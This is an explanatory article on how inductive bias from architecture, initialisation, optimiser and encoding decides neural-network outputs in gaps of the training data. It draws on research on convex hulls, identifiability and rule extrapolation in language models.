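# How Inductive Biases Decide What Neural Networks Do in the Gaps of Their Training Data

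## What are gaps, interpolation, extrapolation and inductive bias?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match a collection of examples, each of which pairs an input with a desired output. The trained network returns an output for every possible input, including inputs unlike any of the examples. The examples alone cannot determine the outputs for these unfamiliar inputs. Whatever else determines them is called inductive bias, and its effects are clearest in gaps, the regions of possible inputs that contain no training data.

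Suppose a dataset has one input x and one output y, with inputs throughout the ranges 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, leaving a gap between 1 and 2. The outputs follow y = 1.5 − x in the first range and y = x − 1.5 in the second. One function that fits every example is f(x) = |x − 1.5|, which continues both lines into the gap until they meet at zero. Another is g(x) = max(|x − 1.5|, 0.5), which stays flat at 0.5 across the gap. The two functions agree on every example but differ by 0.5 at x = 1.5. Both are plausible, and nothing in the examples favors one over the other, yet a network trained on this data will return one definite number at 1.5.

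### Training, support and gaps

Training lowers an average. Write f_θ(x) for the network's output at input x with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the desired one (the squared difference is a common choice). Given n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the training procedure looks for parameters that make

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small. The examples are samples from a training distribution, the process that generates the data and makes some inputs common, some rare and some impossible. Engineers really want a low average loss over that whole distribution, and the sum over n samples is their estimate of it.

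The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs around which every small neighbourhood has non-zero probability. (The definition uses neighbourhoods because any single exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero.) In the example, the support consists of the two intervals 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. A sampling gap is a region inside the support that contains no examples yet. These gaps shrink as data arrive: a hundred examples scattered evenly over the two intervals are about 0.02 apart on average, and ten thousand are about 0.0002 apart. A support gap is a region outside the support, such as the stretch between 1 and 2. It stays the same width even after ten billion examples, because none of them fall there.

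An input is in-distribution if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. An input can be out-of-distribution without falling in a support gap. If a later dataset takes nine tenths of its inputs from the right-hand interval, the distribution has changed, even though every input could have appeared in training. The boundary of the support is also hard to locate in real data. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs on the internet, for example, so whether more data would fill a given gap is often a matter of judgement.

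### Inductive bias

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, gave the standard definition of bias in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another ...", as quoted in Gordon and desJardins' 1995 survey *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*.

We can see why a learner needs such a basis by counting. Suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and the examples include seven of the answers. The other three are unknown, so 2³ = 8 complete labellings fit the examples. For any one of the three unknown inputs, four of those labellings give yes and four give no. A learner that accepts every labelling consistent with the examples therefore has no grounds for a guess. An eighth example would settle one more input, but the labellings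 would still be evenly split on each of the other two. To generalise at all, the learner must exclude some labellings in advance or rank them.

In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out a risk of exclusion. A learner with a fixed language for its concepts may be unable to describe the right concept, and then no amount of data will let it learn that concept. Ranking rules nothing out, but it needs a standard. "Prefer the simpler function" works as a standard only once we say how to measure simplicity. In the V example, f has one corner and g has two, so counting corners favours f. But g takes a shorter path across the hole, so preferring short curves favours g.

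A neural network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, the initial parameter values, the optimiser, any explicit penalty on complexity, the way inputs are encoded and any earlier training on other data.

"Bias" has two other common meanings. In statistics, it is the difference between an estimator's average prediction, over many datasets drawn the same way, and the true value. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses this sense when it calls low-capacity models "high-bias", meaning too inflexible to capture their target. A learner that always extends the arms of the V has a strong inductive bias, but if the V is the true function, its statistical bias at 1.5 is zero. Social bias is the unfair treatment of groups of people, which a network can acquire just by fitting prejudiced examples.

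### Interpolation and extrapolation

With a single input variable, interpolation is prediction at inputs between training examples, and extrapolation is prediction beyond the range they cover. Predicting y at x = 1.5 is interpolation, and predicting it at x = 5 is extrapolation. Both inputs lie in support gaps, so the data may not determine the answer even when the task is interpolation. Ord (2024) points out in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* that neither task is mathematically well posed, since infinitely many functions fit the data, and that people get usable answers only by adding a preference for smoothness, simplicity or some other prior expectation.

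Learning theorists also use "interpolation" in an unrelated sense, to mean that a model reproduces every training example with zero error. The "interpolation threshold" that Freeborn mentions is the capacity at which a model first does this. "Exact fit" is a less ambiguous name. Both f and g fit the training data exactly, so an exact fit still doesn't determine the value at 1.5.

With many input variables, "between" usually means inside the convex hull. A convex combination of points is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and sum to 1, and the convex hull is the set of all such averages. For two points, it is the line segment that joins them, and for three points, it is the triangle they form. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them.

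Ord adds a case that is neither interpolation nor extrapolation. Sometimes all the examples lie in a flat subspace of the possible inputs, for example when one pixel is black in every training photograph. An input outside that subspace is neither between the examples nor further along in any direction they span. Ord calls prediction there hyperpolation, and shows that there can still be grounds for it. If measurements along the line y = −20 follow cos(√(x² + 400)), a natural extension to the plane is the circular ripple cos(√(x² + y²)), which matches the measurements on that line and has a simpler formula. Copying the curve unchanged in the y direction fits the measurements just as well, so choosing the ripple again depends on a preference for simple formulas.

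### Does the distinction survive in high dimensions?

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) defined interpolation as what happens when a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training data, and argued that above roughly 100 dimensions it "almost surely never happens". If so, the common view that networks succeed by interpolating their training data is false.

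In high dimensions, a new point often lies outside the hull because it only has to be more extreme than every training example in one direction, and there are many directions. With 100 examples whose coordinates are independent, a new point falls within their range on any one coordinate with probability 99/101. With 100 coordinates, the chance of this happening on all of them is (99/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 14%. The chance of landing inside the hull is even lower, because the hull fills only part of the box formed by these ranges. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that when there are more dimensions than examples, the examples span only a lower-dimensional subspace, and a new point will almost always lie outside it.

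More data would help, but the amount needed is out of reach. For points spread uniformly over a d-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues (2021) state a theorem that they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988). As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if the number of examples exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if it is smaller. The number needed does grow rapidly with d, but this threshold is far too low. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that the number of examples has to grow like (d/2x)^(d/2) for the hull to fill an expected share e^(−x) of the ball, which is also the chance that a new uniform point lands inside. Taken at face value for d = 100, their formula gives about 10⁹³ examples for an even chance, while the 2021 paper's threshold is about 10¹³, so the error understates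 that paper's case. The lower rate seems to belong to a related problem, whether every sampled point is a corner of the hull.

The rate also depends on the shape of the distribution. For points spread uniformly over a cube, *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid, 1992) found a threshold of about 2.136^d points, or roughly 10³³ in 100 dimensions.

Images do not fill balls or cubes, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (a large set of photographs). They kept a central patch of each image, or a shrunken copy, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images. The share fell roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions and became negligible well before full size. They then turned to the internal representation of a network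 called ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, which describes each image by 512 numbers. Picking 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random gave these average shares of test images inside the hull:

| Collection | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Hull membership depends on the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, and curvature makes that subspace large. New images can therefore fall outside the hull even if images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and so lie on a low-dimensional curved surface, or manifold, within pixel space. The same paper tested this with artificial data. For points on a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions, the number of examples needed for new points to fall inside the hull grew exponentially with the number of dimensions,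 just as it did for unstructured points. This exponential growth did not occur for points in a flat four-dimensional subspace, however large the space around it.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had measured a few months earlier how far test images lie outside the training hull. Every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image was outside it in pixel space, and for CIFAR-10 the same held in a 64-dimensional layer near the output of a trained network. But in pixel space, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, which is less than the average distance between two training images (4,838) and much less than the hull's diameter (13,621). Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from leaving that scope, as when a shoe classifier is given a scan of a liver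 tumour.

### The reply from low-dimensional representations

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the choice of space. Suppose two neurons respond to one quantity, each with a bell-shaped response centred on a different value. On the line of possible values, a test value between two training values is inside their hull. Plotting the two neurons' responses against each other changes only the coordinates, not the task, but it turns the line into a curve. The hull of the two training points is now the straight chord between them, and the test point is off it.

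To find better coordinates, Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took the 128 activity values of the last hidden layer. A second network, an autoencoder, learned to compress those values to 2, 4, 8 or 16 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Feeding the reconstructions back into the frozen classifier showed how much the compression had lost. Four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in a space that small almost all test images lay inside the training hull, compared with about half at 16 dimensions.

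These numbers are consistent with the table above, where at least 90% of test images also fall inside the hull in ten dimensions. The reply adds that a few well-chosen coordinates can carry everything the classifier uses, whereas ten random ones discard most of it. It does not show that the chosen coordinates are the correct ones. A different autoencoder could bend the space differently and move points across the hull's boundary, which is a reason to distrust hull membership as evidence for either side.

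Bonnasse-Gahot's second experiment supports this. In the 16-dimensional space, where test images fell both inside and outside the hull, distance to the nearest training example was the main predictor of correct classification. Images close to an example were usually classified correctly even if they were just outside the hull, while images far from any example were at risk of misclassification even inside it. Hull membership helped predict correct classification in some networks but was unreliable across the full set. One group of poorly performing CIFAR-10 networks departed from the overall pattern on some distance measures. The evidence covers small networks on two easy datasets, so it gives only limited support to claims about larger models.

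The risk of extrapolating depends on the target function as well as on distance from the training data. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) derives error rates for polynomials and deep networks on test distributions that extend beyond the training distribution. How far a method can safely extrapolate depends on how smooth the target function is. If the target grows smoother in its later coordinates, the safe region grows too, which the paper calls a blessing of high dimensionality. These guarantees assume that the target has this smoothness.

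### Which definition suits which question

Whether more data of the same kind would settle an output depends on whether the input is in the support, not whether it is in the hull. The point x = 1.5 is inside the hull of its examples, but no amount of such data will include it. A new point from the high-dimensional ball is almost always outside the hull, yet it is in-distribution by construction, and the empty space around it is a sampling gap. The test photographs in the image experiments also come from the same collections as the training photographs, so "always extrapolation", in the 2021 paper's sense, does not mean "always out-of-distribution".

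The hull remains useful when the inputs are a few quantities with a physical meaning. *Everything all at once* (2025), a study of mixed environmental exposures, uses a seven-dimensional hull to flag estimates outside the observed combinations of pesticides. It warns that regions inside the hull may also have little or no data. Engineers who embed a learned model in an optimisation problem also use the hull, to limit the search to inputs where they trust the model. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) cites the high-dimensional result as a reason to think this limit is too strict, and discusses a larger region.

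Present evidence suggests that distance to the training data in the network's own representation is the better predictor of whether an image classifier will get a particular test image right. When inputs differ along one nameable quantity, such as sequence length, "beyond the range of the examples" keeps its one-dimensional meaning, however many numbers the input contains.

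## Why does infinite data leave some gaps open?

In the V example, the training data cover only the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. With infinite data, a learner would know the training distribution exactly, but the value at x = 1.5 would still be open, as a few lines of algebra show.

Social scientists faced the same problem decades ago. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, separates two reasons why a study can fail to answer its question. The sample may be too small, which is a statistical problem, or even an unlimited sample would not give the answer, which is an identification problem. A quantity is identifiable if the data distribution and the researcher's set of allowed candidate functions together leave only one possible value for it.

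### Changes inside the gap cost nothing

With unlimited data, the average loss over the examples becomes the expected loss over the training distribution. For the squared difference it is

L(f) = ∫ p(x) · [(f(x) − m(x))² + v(x)] dx,

where p(x) is the density of inputs at x, m(x) is the average output there, and v(x) is the variance of the outputs around that average. In the V example the inputs spread evenly over the two intervals, so p(x) is ½ on each interval and zero between them. The outputs have no noise, so v(x) is zero too, and the expected loss reduces to

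L(f) = ½ ∫₀¹ (f(x) − (1.5 − x))² dx + ½ ∫₂³ (f(x) − (x − 1.5))² dx.

A continuous function reaches the minimum only if it follows both arms exactly, because any departure would extend over a small neighbourhood with positive probability and add to the loss. The best function is therefore unique on the support, but neither integral contains f(x) for any x between 1 and 2.

To see how much freedom this leaves, take a smooth bump that equals

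b(x) = exp(4 − 1/((x − 1)(2 − x)))

for x between 1 and 2 and zero everywhere else. It rises to 1 at x = 1.5, and at the edges of the gap the bump and all its derivatives fall to zero. If f is a best function, so is f + c·b for every number c. Starting from f(x) = |x − 1.5|, the prediction at 1.5 becomes c, which could be 0.5 or a million.

Ordinary networks can make such changes easily. A ReLU network is built from units that output max(0, z), and three of these units make a tent:

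t(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 1.5) + max(0, x − 2).

The tent t is zero outside the gap and 0.5 at its centre. Adding it to f(x) = |x − 1.5| gives the flat-bottomed function g from the earlier example. A ReLU network with five hidden units can represent f, g and f + c·t for any other c, so the architecture does not determine which of them the network learns. Gradient descent doesn't directly determine this either, because it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, and the loss does not depend on outputs inside the gap. Those outputs change only as a side effect of changes that improve the fit elsewhere.

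Manski reaches the same conclusion through estimation. To estimate the average output at a point, we can average the outputs of all examples within a distance δ and shrink δ as the sample grows. At x = 0.5 this converges to the right answer, 1. At x = 1.5 the average is about 0.55 for δ = 0.6 and 0.505 for δ = 0.51. Once δ drops below 0.5, there are no examples to average.

Knowing that the true function is smooth doesn't help, because the bump is smooth too. As Manski explains, continuity guarantees that the output at x is close to the output at 1 when x is close enough to 1, but it doesn't determine how close x has to be.

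### Restricting the candidates

An assumption that sets a numerical limit can narrow the range of possible values in the gap. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) assume that a function's derivatives are nowhere more extreme than they are on the support. They call all inference outside the support extrapolation, including inference about the value at x = 1.5. On the arms of the V, the slope is −1 or 1. If the slope stays between those limits in the gap, the function can rise or fall by at most 0.5 between x = 1 and x = 1.5, so its value at 1.5 lies between 0 and 1. This rules out a value of a million but still allows both f and g.

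The same assumption about the second derivative is too strong here. Because the arms are straight, the assumption would require the second derivative to be zero everywhere, making the function a single straight line. No such line fits both arms, so the data contradict the assumption.

If we allow only straight lines, infinite data determine a unique prediction in the gap. The two arms slope in opposite directions, and the line with the lowest expected loss is y = 1, which predicts 1 at x = 1.5 but fits the arms badly. Polynomials of fixed degree are also identifiable. Two polynomials of degree at most k that agree at k + 1 points are identical, because otherwise their difference would have more than k roots. Exact data from any interval, however short, therefore determine such a polynomial everywhere.

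The largest familiar class with this property is the analytic functions, which equal the sum of their Taylor series near every point. Sines, exponentials and all polynomials are analytic. The bump is not, because all its derivatives are zero at x = 1, so its Taylor series there is zero, but the function rises. No analytic function fits the V exactly, because matching the left arm would force it to equal 1.5 − x everywhere.

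A network made of tanh units, which are smooth S-shaped functions, is analytic, so in principle its outputs on the left arm determine its output at every other input. In practice, the network only has to fit the arms very closely, and a close fit doesn't determine its outputs elsewhere. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if we know an analytic function only to within some error ε, however small, its value at a point outside the data can be anything. For any target value, there is a polynomial that stays below ε on the data and equals the target at that point. This is why a sine curve and a polynomial can be almost indistinguishable on one interval and far apart beyond it.

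Trefethen also shows that a bound on the function's size restores some control, to a degree that depends on the region of the complex plane where the bound holds. If the data cover a disc of radius 1 and the bound holds out to radius R, half of the correct digits remain at radius √R. In a long strip of half-width 1, with data at one end, getting three correct digits at a distance of 2π requires data accurate to about 45,000 digits. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) likewise shows that extrapolation, which folklore holds to be hopeless, can work for functions with a known bound, but only for a limited distance beyond the samples.

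Pfister and Bühlmann sort the assumptions that people use in practice into three groups. Some fix a formula with a few parameters, such as a straight line. Others impose a property, such as that the function always rises or that it repeats with a known period. The third group relies on knowledge of the mechanism, such as a physical law. Each assumption excludes functions that fit the data as well as those that remain, so it is an inductive bias. Manski warns that a wrong assumption can show up as a poor fit, as the line y = 1 did, but only where there are data. If two researchers' models agree on all the data and differ only off the support, they cannot determine empirically which is right without collecting a new kind of data.

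### No free lunch, and grue

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that no learning method makes the right choice in every case. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who guesses on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 rules for guessing from what happened on earlier days. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all histories are equally likely, a rule that predicts patterns will continue does no better than a rule that predicts they will break.

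Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because giving every history equal weight amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Nobody has justified that assumption, and it makes learning impossible by construction. They keep the weaker claim that every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. This claim does not need the assumption.

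They then point out that many standard methods take a second input, a model, which is the set of candidates or the prior supplied by the user. Such a method can be justified relative to its model by a proof that it will do about as well as the model permits. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same distinction for the preference for simple hypotheses, which can have a model-relative justification but no absolute one.

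The theorems concern inputs outside the sample, so they apply in a support gap however large the sample is. The usual guarantees of learning theory do not cover such a gap, because they bound the average error on the training distribution, which assigns the gap zero probability. These guarantees extend to the gap only if the model ties the function's values there to its values on the support.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same difficulty in the 1950s with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after the date. The date in grue's definition does not show that grue is the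 more complicated concept, because a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (green and blue swapped) would need a date to define "green". Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the riddle to show that "continue the pattern" does not specify a method, because past data always contain several patterns. Goodman's own answer was that only some predicates are suitable for projecting into the future, but this preference also does not come from the observed emeralds.

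### Densities have a fixed budget

So far the network has modelled how y depends on x, written p(y|x), and nothing constrained it in the gap. Other models describe the inputs themselves by assigning a probability density q(x) to every possible input. Infinite data do constrain these models in the gap, because a density must be non-negative and integrate to 1.

The usual loss for such a model is the average of −log q(x) over the training distribution p, and it is lowest when the model's density q equals p. Suppose a model has the right shape on the two intervals but puts a share s of its total probability in the gap. Its density on the intervals is then (1 − s)·p(x), so its loss exceeds the minimum by −log(1 − s), which is about 0.01 when s is 1% and 0.69 when s is 50%. In the limit of infinite data, the best model therefore puts no probability in the gap.

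This result still requires a candidate that can go to zero in the gap, which a single bell curve cannot do. When fitted to unlimited data from the two intervals, the curve peaks at 1.5, in the middle of the gap, and puts about 37% of its probability between 1 and 2.

Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and assign a probability to each possible next token given the tokens before it. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence, and the probabilities of all sequences sum to 1, so the model defines a density over sequences. Infinite data therefore force the probability of an impossible sequence to zero, but a single zero factor is enough to achieve this. If a prompt already has probability zero, the product is zero whatever the model would write next, so the data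 don't determine how the model continues the prompt if a user types it.

### A language model on impossible prompts

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, built a small case in which they could measure this freedom. They trained a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, on the language aⁿbⁿ. Its sequences consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb or aaabbb. Two rules describe it:

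- R1: the numbers of a's and b's are equal.
- R2: no a comes after a b.

A prompt such as abaa breaks R2, so it has probability zero under the training distribution. No continuation can fix this, but adding two b's would still satisfy R1. Reizinger and colleagues use the term "rule extrapolation" for cases where a model keeps following R1 after the prompt has broken R2. The training loss is the same whether or not a model does this.

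The training set contained every sequence of the language up to length 256. For testing, the researchers used all 256 strings of eight letters. Only five of these can begin or form a valid sequence, which leaves 251 impossible prompts. After ordinary training, the model's completions of these prompts followed R1 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs from different random starting points. Individual runs ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%.

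They also trained two more versions with an extra loss term on the completions of impossible prompts. These completions left the numbers of a's and b's unequal in the adversarial version and made them equal in the oracle version. The extra term covered only the completions, so the prompts stayed improbable.

| Training | Validation loss | Completions that satisfy R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
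| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are close but not identical, and the best rule-follower also has the lowest loss. These differences don't affect the mathematical argument, which shows that the losses can be exactly equal. The experiment shows that real networks can reach nearly the same loss yet behave in opposite ways on impossible prompts. But the two extra versions reached those extremes by training on data from inside the gap, so they don't show that ordinary training would ever reach either one.

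The 43.7% is less impressive next to a model that always stops at once, which would score 27.5% because 69 of the 251 impossible prompts already contain four a's and four b's. Reizinger and colleagues instead put chance at zero, the score of the untrained network. A follow-up, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), reports that a linear model that only ended the sequence scored 27.5% on the same language. A Transformer scored 65.7%, an LSTM (an older recurrent design) 37.6% and Mamba (a newer state-space design) 29.6%, although all three had nearly the same test loss. These are the best values reached during training, averaged over five runs, so they are not directly comparable with the 43.7%. The Transformer clearly did more than stop early, while Mamba scored only slightly above the linear model. Since the data were the same, the differences must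 come from the architectures and how they train.

Mészáros and colleagues also ask what an ideal reasoner would do with an impossible prompt. They start from Solomonoff's prior, which covers every computable explanation and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. When such a reasoner predicts the next item of a single sequence from a computable source, the prior stops mattering as the sequence grows. But it always matters for an impossible prompt, because many different sets of next-token probabilities produce the same distribution over possible sequences. Even infinite training data can't distinguish between them, so the choice depends on the prior.

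### Prompts that are merely rare

Few prompts are impossible in real text. If every sequence has some positive probability, however small, the infinite-data limit determines how a model continues every prompt. But no trained model reaches that limit exactly, and Reizinger and colleagues show that coming close to it still doesn't determine every continuation.

They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss from using a model q when the data come from p. A property of p is ε-non-identifiable if some q has a divergence of at most ε from p but lacks the property. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Xie and colleagues had earlier described an idealised training distribution, a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes with unobserved states). Predicting with its exact next-token probabilities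 solves the task once the prompt contains enough examples.

Reizinger and colleagues then change that distribution only in its answers to prompts with this example format. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3. The altered model gives them 0.44 and 0.46, so its top answer is wrong. This raises the expected loss on each such prompt by about 0.06. If these prompts make up a billionth of the training distribution, the overall loss rises by about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, far too little to notice in a test loss. The prompts become exponentially less probable as they include more examples, so for any ε, a model can be within ε of the ideal loss and still fail the task on all prompts beyond some length.

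The proof shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training finds it. Reizinger and colleagues stress that real language models do learn in context, which they attribute to inductive bias. For practical purposes, a very rare input behaves much like a support gap. An input with probability 10⁻¹² turns up about once in a trillion examples, and until then something other than data determines the output.

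Their third case concerns fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different parameters. Further training on identical data may then change them in different ways, because each update depends on the parameters. So even data that determined a network's output on every input would not determine how fine-tuning changes it.

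### When more data helps

Many support gaps come from the way the data are collected. Records up to today contain nothing from next year, and a source limited to sequences of at most 256 tokens will never produce one of 300, however long it runs. Pfister and Bühlmann mention a drug trial in adults when doctors want to know about infants. Enrolling ten times as many adults would make the estimate for adults more precise but would still provide no data on infants.

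Excluded combinations are harder to spot because each part may be common. Suppose every patient over 60 in a dataset received drug A and every younger patient received drug B. Both age groups and both drugs appear thousands of times, but nobody over 60 took B. Manski shows that we then can't identify the effect of changing the drug while holding age fixed unless we assume something about the form of the function. The same problem arises when the training data for a Boolean function (one with yes-or-no inputs and output) leave out certain input patterns.

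New data help when they come from a changed source that includes points in the gap, preferably points where the remaining candidates disagree. How much one observation narrows the choice depends on how many candidates are left. If only c in f + c·t is unknown, a single noise-free measurement at x = 1.5 determines it. If any continuous function is allowed, the same measurement fixes the value at one point and leaves a gap on either side. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, derive conditions under which one sample from outside the support is enough for identification. These conditions concern the smoothness of the surface on which the data lie and how the new distribution differs from the old one, so they too have to come from outside the training data.

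## Where does a network's inductive bias come from, and how is it measured?

When the training data don't determine an output, the training procedure still produces one, and we can see how in a small enough model. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with desired output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). At the input (1, 0), these three pairs give outputs of 5, 3 and 1.

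### Smallest-norm fits

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss. For the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)·(1, 2), which is always a multiple of the training input. Weights that start at zero can therefore only reach multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple that fits the data is (1, 2) itself. This is the exact fit with the smallest norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), because every other exact fit equals (1, 2) plus a nonzero vector perpendicular to it, which increases the norm.

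Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, give the general result for linear models with at least as many weights as examples. If the rows of X are linearly independent training inputs, y holds the desired outputs and w⁰ the initial weights, gradient descent ends at

w = w⁰ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw⁰).

The added term is a combination of training inputs, so any part of w⁰ perpendicular to all of them survives training unchanged. In the small model, a start at (2, −1) leads to (3, 1). Changing the optimiser or the units also changes the result:

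| Training | Final weights | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (2, −1) | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Adam from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0), with x₂ in units a tenth the size | (0.012, 0.249) | 0.012 |

Adam is an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so here both weights move by equal amounts. In the last row, the training input becomes (1, 20). It carries the same information, but the second weight now has the larger gradient and accounts for nearly all of the fit. This is the simplest case of input encoding acting as a bias.

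Earlier training affects the result by setting the starting weights. If the weights (2, −1) came from a previous dataset, fine-tuning on the new example would preserve their contribution of 2 to the output at (1, 0). An explicit penalty can remove that contribution. Weight decay, the most common penalty, adds (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, which shrinks the part of the weights perpendicular to the training input to zero from any starting point. With a very small λ, the weights end close to (1, 2) but take a long time to get there. With λ = 1, they end at (0.83, 1.67), and the output at the training example is 4.17 instead of 5.

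### The neural tangent kernel and spectral bias

A neural network's output is not linear in its parameters, but a small enough step changes it almost linearly. Write g(x) for the gradient of the output f(x) with respect to all the parameters. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is the dot product k(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′). It tells us how much a correction at x′ also moves the output at x. With tiny steps, a learning rate η and half the summed squared error as the loss, the output at any input changes at the rate

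df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

The sum includes only training examples, but x can be any input, including one in a gap. The kernel therefore determines how corrections at the examples spread to inputs with no training data.

In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training. Under a standard scaling of the weights, the change shrinks as the layers get wider, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays fixed. We can then solve the equation. Put the values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) into a matrix K, and let v be an eigenvector of K, meaning a pattern over the training examples that K only multiplies by a number λ. The part of the training error that follows this pattern shrinks as

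e(t) = e(0)·exp(−ηλt).

The error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ falls to 1% of its initial size after a time of 4.6/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate, so a pattern with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long to learn.

For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the patterns are sine and cosine waves. In a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and bias terms, the eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/m² for high frequencies m, because the kernel has a sharp corner where its two inputs are equal. A wave of frequency 20 therefore takes about four times as long to learn as one of frequency 10. This tendency to fit low frequencies first is called spectral bias.

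It matters even if training continues to an exact fit. With a fixed kernel, gradient descent finds the exact fit whose parameters are closest to their initial values. This is the smallest-norm rule again, with g(x) in place of x. High-frequency waves require large parameter changes, so the final function contains little more of them than is needed to fit the examples.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that kernel theory shows these models generalise well when the patterns with large eigenvalues line up with the target. They add that this describes how a bias has to match the task, but not why it so often does. The theory also leaves out feature learning, the changes in a network's internal representation during training, because it assumes a fixed kernel.

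### Architecture and the single-example test

A fully connected layer that turns one 28-by-28 image into another has 784² = 614,656 weights, one for each pair of input and output pixels. A convolutional layer can also do this with a single five-by-five filter, which has 25 weights. Each output pixel then depends only on nearby input pixels (locality), and the same 25 weights apply at every position (weight sharing). The weights the layer learns from the middle of the image therefore also determine its response at the edges, even if the edges were black in every training image.

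Attention, the central operation in a Transformer, also uses the same learned weights at every position. It gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, with more weight on those whose contents match better. Any position can draw on any other in the context window, however far away, so attention has no built-in locality.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by training networks to copy their input, with a single image of a handwritten 7 as the training set. Two obvious functions fit it exactly, the identity, which copies every image, and the constant function, which always returns the 7. Every network in the study could represent the identity.

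| Network | Typical output for a new image |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1 layer | The 7 mixed with random noise |
| Fully connected, 6 layers | Close to the 7 |
| Convolutional, up to 5 layers | Close to the new image |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | Edges of the new image |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | The 7 |

In the one-layer fully connected network, the single image supplies 784 equations for 614,656 weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trained network reproduces the part of a new image that is proportional to the 7 and passes the rest through its random initial weights. Its starting point therefore still affects the output, as (2, −1) did in the small model. In a one-layer convolutional network, every patch of the 7 gives another equation for the same few weights. If enough patches are linearly independent, only the identity fits exactly, so the network can learn it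 from one image.

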